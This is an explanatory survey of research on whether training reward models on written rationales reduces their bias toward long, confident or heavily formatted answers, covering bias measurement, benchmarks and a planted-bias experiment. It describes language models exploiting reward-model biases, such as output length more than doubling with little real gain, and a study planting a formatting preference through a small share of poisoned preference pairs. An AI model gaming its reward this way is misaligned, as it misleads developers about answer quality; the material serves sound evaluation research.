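# Whether training reward models on explanations reduces their bias toward long, confident and heavily formatted answers

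## Reward models, written reasons, and biases toward length and style

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers. Developers use its judgments to train the language model or to select among its outputs, because having people judge every answer would be slow and expensive. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a flaw in the reward model tends to reappear in the language model. One well-documented flaw is a preference for long, heavily formatted or confident-sounding answers beyond what their quality justifies. Since 2024, several research groups have trained reward models on both the preferences and written reasons for them, partly to try to reduce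 this bias.

Reward models come in two main kinds, which Wu's 2025 survey, *Sailing by the Stars*, calls scalar and generative. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces this score. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, usually after a written reason, or rationale. Some hybrids output both a score and text.

### Learning from preference pairs

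The training data for a scalar reward model consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is preferred (the chosen answer) and which is not (the rejected one). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

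Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2. It depends only on the gap between the scores, not on why one answer was better.

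This is how length gets in. Suppose the score is the sum of an estimate of quality and a weight $w$ times the answer's length. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is then

$$-(1-p)(\ell_c - \ell_r)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label and $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the two lengths. Every pair with a longer chosen answer pushes $w$ up, and every pair with a shorter one pushes it down. The push is strongest where $p$ is low, that is, on pairs whose labels the model cannot yet explain by quality. If chosen answers are longer on the whole, and the quality estimate does not already account for this, $w$ ends up above zero.

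Even a small imbalance toward longer answers can bias a reward model. In the dialogue test data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the chosen answer was longer in 58% of pairs. A model that used only which answer was longer could lower its average loss on such data from 0.693 to 0.680. The gain is small, but length is far easier to detect in a text than factual accuracy. Relying on length also inflates the usual accuracy figure because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, ranking by length alone would score 100% on the 58% of pairs where the longer answer won.

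Some of this preference may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. Length bias refers only to the part of it that quality does not justify.

### How researchers found the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on data about helpful and harmless answers, used it to score 4,000 outputs of a language model, and found that longer outputs tended to score higher. They described length as a confounder and suggested that annotators lean toward longer text. The correlation alone does not establish a bias toward length, because the longer outputs could also have been better.

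In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and compared each model with a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy of "pick the longer" | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (question answering, human labels) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions, labels from upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
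| RLCD (dialogue, machine-made labels) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The reward models depended on length much more than the labels warranted. The WebGPT data had the weakest length imbalance, yet the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues base their explanation on tracking individual pairs through training. For most pairs, the model's predictions stayed close to even. Where it became confident, the longer answer was usually the one labeled better, and most of its confident mistakes favored the longer answer. When the researchers trained a language model against the WebGPT reward model, its average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained once they compared outputs of similar length.

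Evening out the lengths in the data removed the correlation with length on WebGPT but left accuracy at 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. All of these models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Judges can also be biased toward formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained a pattern such as bold text, removed the pattern, and asked several judges to compare the two versions. A judge with no preference for formatting would pick the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases, and Skywork-Critic, a generative reward model, picked it in 99.25%. Writing a verdict as text evidently does not prevent this bias by itself.

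They also introduced the bias deliberately by adding pairs to a preference dataset that had no bold text or lists. In each added pair, the chosen answer had bold text or a list, and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The reward model trained on the clean data preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. Adding bold-text pairs equal to 0.7% of the data raised the preference for bold text to 88.0%, and adding the same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. The slope given above suggests why a few hundred pairs were enough. When two answers differ only in formatting, quality cannot explain the label, so the whole correction changes how the model scores formatting.

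Reward models still have biases related to length and style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text with a correction that uses no rationales.

### Four ways a reason can enter training

Rationales can serve quite different purposes in training, as a preference pair from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A names an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of the American war. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI being a weak king. A is labeled as the better answer, and a human annotator's reason is that B contains historical inaccuracies. A generative reward model also chose A, but wrote that both answers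 were factually correct and praised A's structure and "comprehensive approach".

**Text to predict.** Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add the rationale as a second thing to learn. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model itself on preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. The model's own probabilities for the two answers, relative to those of a frozen copy, take the place of the scores. The loss becomes

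$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) - \gamma \log \pi(\text{reason} \mid \text{prompt, A beats B})$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two implied scores, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the text of the reason, and $\gamma$ sets how much the reason counts. For the French Revolution pair, the model learns to favour A over B and, separately, to write out why A won. The first term is the same as in ordinary DPO. The reason can affect the preference only indirectly, because both tasks share the same weights.

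*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Con-J, a method in which the model reads both answers, writes a rationale and then names the better one. The researchers sample eight judgments per pair and sort them by whether the verdict matches the label. If all eight verdicts agree, they prompt the model with a hint to get a judgment for the other side. They then train the model to prefer the judgments with correct verdicts, including their rationales. Nobody checks the rationales, so a judgment that praised answer A's "comprehensive approach" would count as good if the label favored A.

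Con-J is a borderline case of rationale supervision, meaning training in which the text of rationales, as well as the label, shapes the reward model. The model writes the rationales itself, and they are sorted using only the label, but the model is then trained on the sorted texts.

**Text for a scorer to read.** Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, keep the scalar reward model and change its input. A language model writes a critique of each answer separately, and the researchers append it to that answer. Leaving out a margin term for how strong the preference was, the loss changes from

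$$-\log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) \quad \text{to} \quad -\log \sigma\big(r(A + \text{critique of } A) - r(B + \text{critique of } B)\big)$$

If the critique of B points out the error about Louis XVI, the scorer can use that information without knowing any history. The approach needs a new critique for every answer it scores later. It also leaves the training incentive unchanged, because the scorer can still lower the loss by using any feature of the combined text that correlates with the label, including features of the critique.

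Wang and colleagues have a generative reward model write a critique and a verdict, then compare its critique with a person's. A wrong verdict earns 0. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if the main arguments of the two critiques overlap enough. For the French Revolution pair, the critique about A's comprehensive approach earns 1, and a critique that identifies B's historical errors earns $1+\lambda$. Rewarding only the verdict would give both critiques the same score.

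The newest version of this idea, from October 2026, grades the critique more finely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a helper model on human critiques to list the points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover. It marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the bonus is $\lambda$ times

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ count the three outcomes. A critique that gets one point right and misses another earns two thirds of the bonus. If it misstates the second point, it earns half.

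### The case for reasons, and the worry

Rationales might reduce these biases because a preference label doesn't show why one answer was preferred. Just and colleagues note that people may prefer a longer answer in one pair because it is comprehensive and a shorter one in another because it is concise. Without the reason, a model has to infer which difference mattered and may learn the wrong cue. A rationale that mentions the error about Louis XVI identifies the difference that mattered in that pair. For Con-J, Ye and colleagues argue more formally that a model that must predict both the rationale and the verdict needs internal representations that serve both. They assume that the rationale is less affected by bias in the labels. Their argument depends mostly on this assumption, which is open to doubt in their own method because the labels determine which rationales the model learns from.

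A written reason may itself praise length or polish. The model-written critique of the French Revolution answers does this, and the pattern seems to be common. Wang and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for correct verdicts used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" more often than the model they trained on human critiques. Language models also wrote the rationales in the 2024 experiments, and GPT-4's strong preference for bold text suggests that such models may share the bias their rationales are supposed to correct. Human reasons can have the same problem, because an annotator who chose an answer for its length will say so if they are honest.

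Just and colleagues show mathematically that rationales can improve the prediction of preferences when they carry information about the label that the prompt and answers do not. But in a dataset where longer answers usually win, a rationale such as "A is more thorough" can be highly informative about the label, so a reward model could get better at predicting biased labels without becoming less biased. The content of the rationales may also affect the result. Just and colleagues observed much shorter outputs when the rationales mentioned conciseness, and rationales that mention thoroughness could plausibly have the opposite effect.

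### Less biased than what?

Whether rationales reduce bias depends first on the model used for comparison. The natural baseline is label-only training, in which the model learns only from the preference label, even if it writes text before its verdict. A fair comparison would start both models from the same base and train them on the same preference pairs. Comparing a generative model trained on rationales with a scalar one is less informative, because the two also differ in architecture and training objective. Ye and colleagues attribute part of Con-J's expected robustness to its staying closer to the original language model, which is unrelated to the content of the rationales. For methods that use human critiques, a much closer match is a generative model that writes critiques but is rewarded only for its verdict.

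Reducing one bias can increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared in runs without the penalty. The experiment involved no rationales, but it shows why a result on length alone cannot support a claim about style or confidence.

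Finally, results depend on the measure. Some tests use fixed pairs of answers. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses RM-Bench pairs in which the better answer has the plainer or shorter style, and a second benchmark with separate subsets for length, visual polish and assertiveness. Other tests use what a language model writes after training against the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found no reported evidence that could settle this for any of them. Shorter outputs are ambiguous too, since a language model may write less for reasons unrelated to how its reward model scores length.

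## How to separate a liking for length or style from a liking for quality

Suppose a test set has 1,000 preference pairs, and people chose the longer answer in 700 of them. Two hypothetical reward models have almost the same accuracy on this set.

| | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer (700 pairs) | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer (300 pairs) | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
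| Model A | 90% | 50% | 78.0% | 40 points |
| Model B | 80% | 74% | 78.2% | 6 points |

Models A and B differ much more than their overall accuracy suggests. When the shorter answer is better, model A does no better than chance. Across all 1,000 pairs, model A picks the longer answer 780 times and model B picks it 638 times.

### Splitting accuracy by length

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) define length bias as accuracy when the chosen answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter. Anyone with a labeled test set can calculate this without new data.

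It also shows how much overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. If the longer answer won in half the pairs, model A would score 70% and model B 77%. If it won in 90%, model A would score 86% and model B 79%. A test set with the same length imbalance as the training data therefore favors the more biased model.

The accuracy gap is noisy when one group is small. With only 300 pairs in the smaller group, the 95% confidence interval for model B's gap runs from about 0 to 12 points. The gap also shrinks as a model gets better at judging quality, even if it relies on length as much as before. Suppose the log-odds of a correct verdict are $q + w$ when the chosen answer is longer and $q - w$ when it is shorter, where $q$ is the evidence from quality and $w$ is the weight on length. With $q = 1$ and $w = 1$, the two accuracies are 88% and 50%, a gap of 38 points. Raising $q$ to 3 without changing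 $w$ gives 98% and 88%, a gap of 10. Training on rationales could therefore narrow the gap by teaching a reward model to recognize more errors, without reducing the weight it gives to length. Comparing log-odds instead of accuracies avoids this shrinkage, and gives a $w$ of 1.10 for model A and 0.17 for model B.

Using the gap to measure bias also assumes that the labels are correct. If the annotators favored long answers, a model that reproduced every label would share their bias but have a gap of zero. A model that judged only quality would seem to prefer short answers, because most of the annotators' mistakes would be in pairs where they chose the longer one. An unbiased model will also show a gap if the pairs won by the shorter answer are harder, because it will do worse on them.

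Some tests use only one side of the split. *BiasReducer* includes a set of 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. In every pair, the answer people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Five scalar reward models averaged 32.8% on these pairs, well below chance. An advantage over most of the tests described below is that the answers are real, unedited text. But a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%, so a high score could come from a bias toward short answers.

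### Matching pairs on length

Another control is to compare models only on pairs whose answers are about equally long. A weight on length then has almost no effect on the verdict. Under the formula above, models A and B would score 75% and 77% on such pairs. These scores better reflect how well the two models judge quality, but they don't measure length bias. Matching also excludes the pairs in which one answer is longer because it covers more.

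It also does not remove everything that tends to come with length. Zou and colleagues studied prompted judges, which are general-purpose models instructed to compare answers, on questions about images. In one example, the question is about a park whose name does not appear in the picture. One answer points this out, while the other gives an invented name, supposedly read on a bench. The judge prefers the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the picture does not give the name.

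Zou and colleagues define informativeness bias as a preference for the answer with more explanations, facts or examples, even when it is wrong. They measured it as a gap in accuracy, sorting the pairs by which answer was more informative instead of which was longer. After they equalized the lengths, the gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that informativeness is the root cause of length bias, but the results show only that most of the preference for informative answers remains when length is equal. These judges were not trained reward models, but a reward model trained on rationales that praise detail could plausibly have the same problem, and matching on length would not reveal it.

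### Telling filler from completeness

A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more, so a good test would lengthen some answers without improving them and shorten others by removing something useful.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five prompted judges on both padded and truncated answers. Fifty pairs compared short answers, averaging 64 words, with versions that a language model had padded to an average of 178 words without adding facts. Another 25 pairs compared full answers, averaging 485 words, with the same answers cut at a sentence boundary to an average of 182 words. A judge that rewards only length should prefer the longer text in both sets. A judge that rewards completeness should prefer the full answers to the truncated ones but show no preference for the padded ones. A judge that rewards neither should pick the full answers over the truncated ones no more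 often than chance.

The padding score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Padding score | Padding score when the judge must first analyze step by step | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
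| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

In both the padded and the truncated pairs, the longer text is a little under three times as long as the shorter one, so the results are roughly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro always preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, which would be a score of +1.00 on the padding scale. Its score for padding was +0.40, so it evidently responds to completeness and also has some liking for length. Claude Sonnet 4 shows no liking for padding under the simple prompt. The truncated pairs alone cannot separate these two judges, because a judge that always picked the longer text would also get them all right.

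In 16 of the 50 pairs in the padding set, the supposedly expanded version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but the longer text in them is the original answer, so preferring it doesn't show a preference for padding. The other 34 pairs would give a cleaner measure. No human checked that the padding was useless, and some readers may find a more elaborate explanation clearer.

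The step-by-step column is relevant to rationales because it shows what happened when the judges had to write more before their verdict. The padding score rose for four judges and stayed the same for the fifth. With 50 pairs, no single change is reliable. The same instruction lowered the preference for Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Writing out an analysis may therefore affect length bias and style bias differently, which is a reason to measure them separately.

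Formatting can be useful too. To see how far people share the judges' preference for Markdown, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two annotators are very few, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, a human rate like this is a better baseline for style bias than assuming that readers don't care about formatting.

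### Rewriting an answer to change only its style

A more direct approach is to change the length or style of one answer and see how its score changes. But language models usually do the rewriting, and they change other things as well.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with film reviews. The researchers added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began, but it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 in its original form and −5.6 after the rewrite, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because neither has typos.

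Their method makes this comparison throughout. For a long answer $y$, the estimated effect of length on the reward $r$ is

$$r\big(\text{lengthen}(\text{shorten}(y))\big) - r\big(\text{shorten}(y)\big)$$

averaged over many answers, with the two steps in the opposite order for answers that start out short. The unwanted changes cancel out under two assumptions: they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they add to the reward separately from the attribute under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length. Shortening an answer removes content, and lengthening it again means inventing some, so the two directions probably introduce different errors.

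When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They argue that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This is a fair objection to correlations like the one Shen and colleagues found between length and reward. It is weaker against the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues planted a formatting bias, because those researchers knew exactly how the paired answers differed. Reber and colleagues also tested a reward model built to reduce length bias and other biases. It had improved less on length than it had seemed to, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

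Quality is easier to hold fixed when answers can be checked. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use school mathematics problems with three solutions each: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one that a model has expanded from about 170 words to 477. By their standard, length should not change the reward when correctness is the same, and in particular should not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong solution. This approach is limited mainly to mathematics and programming, because few other questions have answers that can be checked so cleanly.

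### RM-Bench's grid of styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines rewriting with known errors. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted factual mistakes into its own correct answers, and annotators confirmed the mistakes. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem and kept one right and one wrong, using reference solutions or automatic tests to tell them apart. The fourth category is safety, where the better answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that only sounds dangerous.

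Each answer exists in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarized the plain version to make a concise one. Pairing each style of the better answer with each style of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Worse answer: concise | Worse answer: detailed | Worse answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
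| **Better answer: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Better answer: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Better answer: detailed, with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Hard accuracy is the average over the three cells where the better answer has the plainer or shorter style. Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score in the 2024 paper, reached 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard comparisons. Its ability to detect the errors was the same in all three cases, so most of the 42-point difference between easy and hard must come from style.

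Hard accuracy has the same weakness as a test set made only of pairs in which the shorter answer won. A rule that always picked the plainer style would score 100% on hard comparisons and 0% on easy ones. One model in the paper, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, leaned toward the plainer style. It scored 69.4% on hard comparisons, far above Skywork, but only 57.5% on easy ones and 67.6% on normal ones. A rise in hard accuracy is good evidence of less bias only if easy and normal accuracy do not fall.

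The difference in length that the grid tests also varies widely by subject. For general questions, a concise better answer averages 40 tokens and a detailed worse answer averages 406. For code, the averages are 503 and 623. Concise versions may also differ in more than style, because a summary can leave out the sentence that contained the error. None of the three styles varies how confident an answer sounds.

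Published scores are not always comparable, because papers can average them differently. Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a hard accuracy of 45.1% for InternLM2-7B-Reward, while *BiasReducer* (2026) reports 58.3% for the same model. Liu and colleagues weighted the four subjects equally. *BiasReducer* weights them by number of prompts, so safety, the subject where this model does best, makes up a third of the total. With equal weights, the *BiasReducer* figure would be 46.9%. The 11-point difference from averaging alone is larger than many claimed improvements, so the averaging method also needs to be checked when comparing scores of models trained on critiques.

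Hard accuracy seems to be related to the results of later training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models from one series and the language models trained against them. When a reward model had higher hard accuracy on general questions, the results of the language model trained against it depended less on style. Four models are too few to tell how strong the relationship is.

### The bias sensitivity rate

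Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrite both answers in a pair so that style works against quality. For a test of confident tone, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash makes the better answer less assertive and the worse answer more so. The resulting benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, compares each judge's verdicts before and after the rewrite. Its main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

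$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of verdicts correct before the rewrite and wrong after it}}{\text{number of verdicts correct before the rewrite}}$$

If a reward model judges 780 pairs correctly and then gets 78 of them wrong after the rewrite, the rate is 10%. Counting only pairs it first judged correctly keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as bias. For every bias except length, the researchers also left out pairs whose rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one. This limits the influence of length on those tests but does not remove it.

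The rate counts correct verdicts that turn wrong but leaves out wrong verdicts that turn right. A judge that flipped a coin each time would have a rate of 50% without any bias, since half of its correct verdicts would turn wrong by chance and just as many wrong ones would turn right. The omission also matters for good models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent scalar model, has a rate of about 11%, but it lost 288 correct verdicts and gained 243, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues report the changes in both directions alongside the rate, and the difference between the two directions often indicates bias better than the rate does.

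Their filtering may also make the test easier. For most of the biases, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those where it still agreed with the human label. This removes pairs in which the rewrite changed which answer was better, but it also removes pairs in which the new style led Gemini to choose the worse answer. Those may be the pairs most likely to mislead a reward model.

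### Length-controlled win rates

Many studies of reward models report how good a language model is after training against them. A common measure is AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer. GPT-4 Turbo favors longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

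Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta \ell / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because $\tanh$ levels off, very large differences in length count for little more than moderate ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. If $\theta = 0.4$, $\phi = 0.8$, the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, and the instruction term is zero, the predicted win rate is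 73% with the length term and 60% without it.

The correction made the two prompts matter much less, with the baseline's win rate now ranging from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the regression can wrongly attribute to shortness a loss that is due to poor quality. Dubois and colleagues kept GPT-4's answers where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. This output had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% and a corrected one of 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

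The bigger problem for a study of reward models is that the win rate corrects for the length bias of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and provides little information about the reward model used in training. A biased reward model could train a language model to write answers twice as long, and the correction would remove most of the evidence. Studies should therefore report average length next to the win rate, although that measure is ambiguous too. It would be more direct to fit the same regression to the reward model's own choices, with the human label as an additional term, so that the coefficient on length describes the reward model.

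### A comparison that would isolate the rationales

A fair test of rationale supervision must give both reward models, one trained with rationales and one without, the same base model, preference pairs and amount of computation. Researchers would also test each model twice, once when it gives a verdict immediately and once when it writes a rationale first.

| | Immediate verdict | Rationale first, then verdict |
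|---|---|---|
| **Trained on labels only** | starting point | effect of writing a rationale |
| **Trained on labels and rationales** | effect of training on rationales | both effects together |

If the model trained on rationales is less biased even when it gives its verdict immediately, the training has changed how it evaluates answers. If writing first reduces bias equally in both models, the benefit comes from writing, and label-only training would be enough. If bias falls only when the rationale-trained model writes first (the lower right cell), that would suggest the model has learned to write useful reasons but has to write them out before its verdict to benefit from them.

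Equal computation is hard to arrange because rationales add text. To match it, the label-only model would need more passes through the data or more pairs, and either could change its bias. A third model, trained on rationales taken from other pairs with the same verdict, would help. It would process as much text in the same style, but the reasons would not fit the answers. Any advantage of the real rationales over the mismatched ones must then come from their information about the pair.

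Researchers should run the same tests on every reward model, measuring: accuracy split by length and compared in log-odds, accuracy on the easy and hard comparisons in RM-Bench, how often verdicts change in each direction after an answer is rewritten, and how the model scores padded and truncated answers. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the differences between models exceed normal variation between runs. Researchers could then train the same language model against each reward model and have people compare answers of similar length, to see whether any reduction in bias carries over to the language model.

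## An experiment with planted bias: Con-J with and without written reasons

The most direct test of whether rationales reduce bias is an experiment with Con-J, a generative reward model that learns from its own judgments. Ye and colleagues trained reward models on data in which they had made a stylistic cue predict the label, then measured how much each model relied on the cue. One version of Con-J wrote rationales and another gave only verdicts, but both started from the same base model and learned from the same preference pairs. The work dates from October 2024 and uses Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is small and old by current standards. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a revised account that includes some exact accuracies missing from the preprint.

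### How Con-J learns from its own judgments

Con-J is prompted to choose the answer that is best in "coherence, accuracy, coverage, and overall quality", so completeness counts in an answer's favor. In one example, the task is to find the height of a prism with a volume of 96 and a base area of 16. One answer explains the formula and gets 6, while the other gives 96 / 16 = 5. A good rationale would point out the calculation error.

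The researchers use the label to sort each pair's eight sampled judgments into correct and incorrect. They also count a judgment as incorrect if it names no winner or exceeds the 512-token limit. Without a penalty for overlong judgments, Con-J's outputs kept getting longer during training.

To get both a correct and an incorrect judgment for every pair, the researchers also use hints. They tell the model once that the right answer is better and once that the wrong one is, and ask for a rationale each time. In the second case, the model has to argue that 5 is a better answer than 6 for the prism's height. Their algorithm adds these two hinted judgments for every preference pair, even when the eight samples disagree.

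Without the hints, Con-J's accuracy falls from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics and from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing. Part of the drop may come from less data, since a pair with eight identical verdicts then adds no training data. Still, much of Con-J's accuracy evidently comes from rationales that the model wrote to justify a verdict it had been given.

The training method is direct preference optimization, applied to judgments instead of answers. For a correct judgment $j^+$ and an incorrect one $j^-$, the loss is

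$$-\log \sigma\left(\eta \log\frac{\pi(j^+)}{\pi_0(j^+)} - \eta \log\frac{\pi(j^-)}{\pi_0(j^-)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the base model, and $\eta$ sets the scale. Because a judgment consists of a rationale $r$ and a verdict $v$, its log-probability has two parts:

$$\log \pi(j) = \log \pi(r) + \log \pi(v \mid r)$$

If the model writes in its rationale that answer 2 contains a calculation error, it will almost certainly choose answer 1, so training can hardly make that verdict more likely. The model can then lower the loss mainly by making such rationales more probable. Con-J therefore learns preferences largely by learning which rationales to write.

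In the version without rationales, the correct and incorrect judgments differ by a single digit. The loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\eta(z - z_0))$, where $z$ is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct verdict and $z_0$ is the same quantity for the frozen copy. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss of a scalar reward model, so both kinds of model can lower their loss by using any feature that predicts the label, including length.

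### Planting the bias

The researchers used mathematics problems and kept only the pairs in which the chosen answer was correct and the rejected answer was wrong. They then added a cue to a share $\gamma$ of the training pairs, testing two different cues in separate experiments.

- **Format.** GPT-4o restated the chosen answer in simple, accessible language and the rejected answer in precise mathematical language, with instructions to keep the length and meaning the same. Despite its name, this cue involves no headings, lists or bold text. It teaches a preference for a conversational style over a formal one.
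- **Verbosity.** GPT-4o restated the chosen answer, and the researchers appended the restatement to the original. They describe the added text as a rephrasing without new information. However, the prompt that they reproduce asks for a numbered list of key points, so the cue seems to combine extra length with a list, and a model could learn to look for either.

Each model was then tested on two sets. In the reversed set, the rejected answer has the conversational style or the redundant summary, so the cue favors the wrong answer. The other set is the original test data. A model that checks the solutions should do about equally well on both sets, while one that relies on the cue should do much worse on the reversed set.

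The researchers compared Con-J with a scalar reward model and with a version of Con-J that neither trains on rationales nor writes them. At $\gamma = 1$, all three judged more than 99% of the biased training pairs correctly.

The labels in this experiment are all correct, because the chosen answer always has the right solution. The model can use the cue as a shortcut, but it could also reach the same verdict by checking the mathematics. Human length bias is often worse, since annotators sometimes choose an inferior answer because it is longer. Given a hint based on such a label, Con-J would have to explain why the inferior answer is better. The experiment therefore shows how rationales affect learning from a misleading correlation, but not from mistaken labels.

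### Less reliance on length, but no better judgment

On the reversed test, the version without rationales scored significantly below Con-J once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.2 for the format cue and 0.33 for the verbosity cue. On the unmodified test, the two were about equally accurate. Con-J also outperformed the scalar model after training on biased data. Ye and colleagues show most of these results as curves but give exact figures for one condition. They trained both versions of Con-J with the verbosity cue in every pair, then split each version's accuracy on the unmodified test by length.

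| | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when it is not longer | Gap | Weight on length in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 68.0% | 58.7% | 9.2 points | 0.20 |
| Con-J without rationales | 83.0% | 47.1% | 35.9 points | 0.85 |

The last column gives the weight $w$ on length, calculated as half the difference between the two log-odds when accuracy is split by length. Length has about a quarter as much weight in the version with rationales as in the version without. This result is more convincing than a score on the reversed test alone because the answers are unedited. It also shows that a preference learned from appended summaries carried over to ordinary differences in length, and much more so in the model without rationales.

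The similar overall accuracy of the two models hides this difference, as it did for the hypothetical models A and B. Their overall scores would be identical if the chosen answer were longer in 43% of the test pairs. If it were longer in half of them, the version without rationales would score 65.1% and the version with rationales 63.3%.

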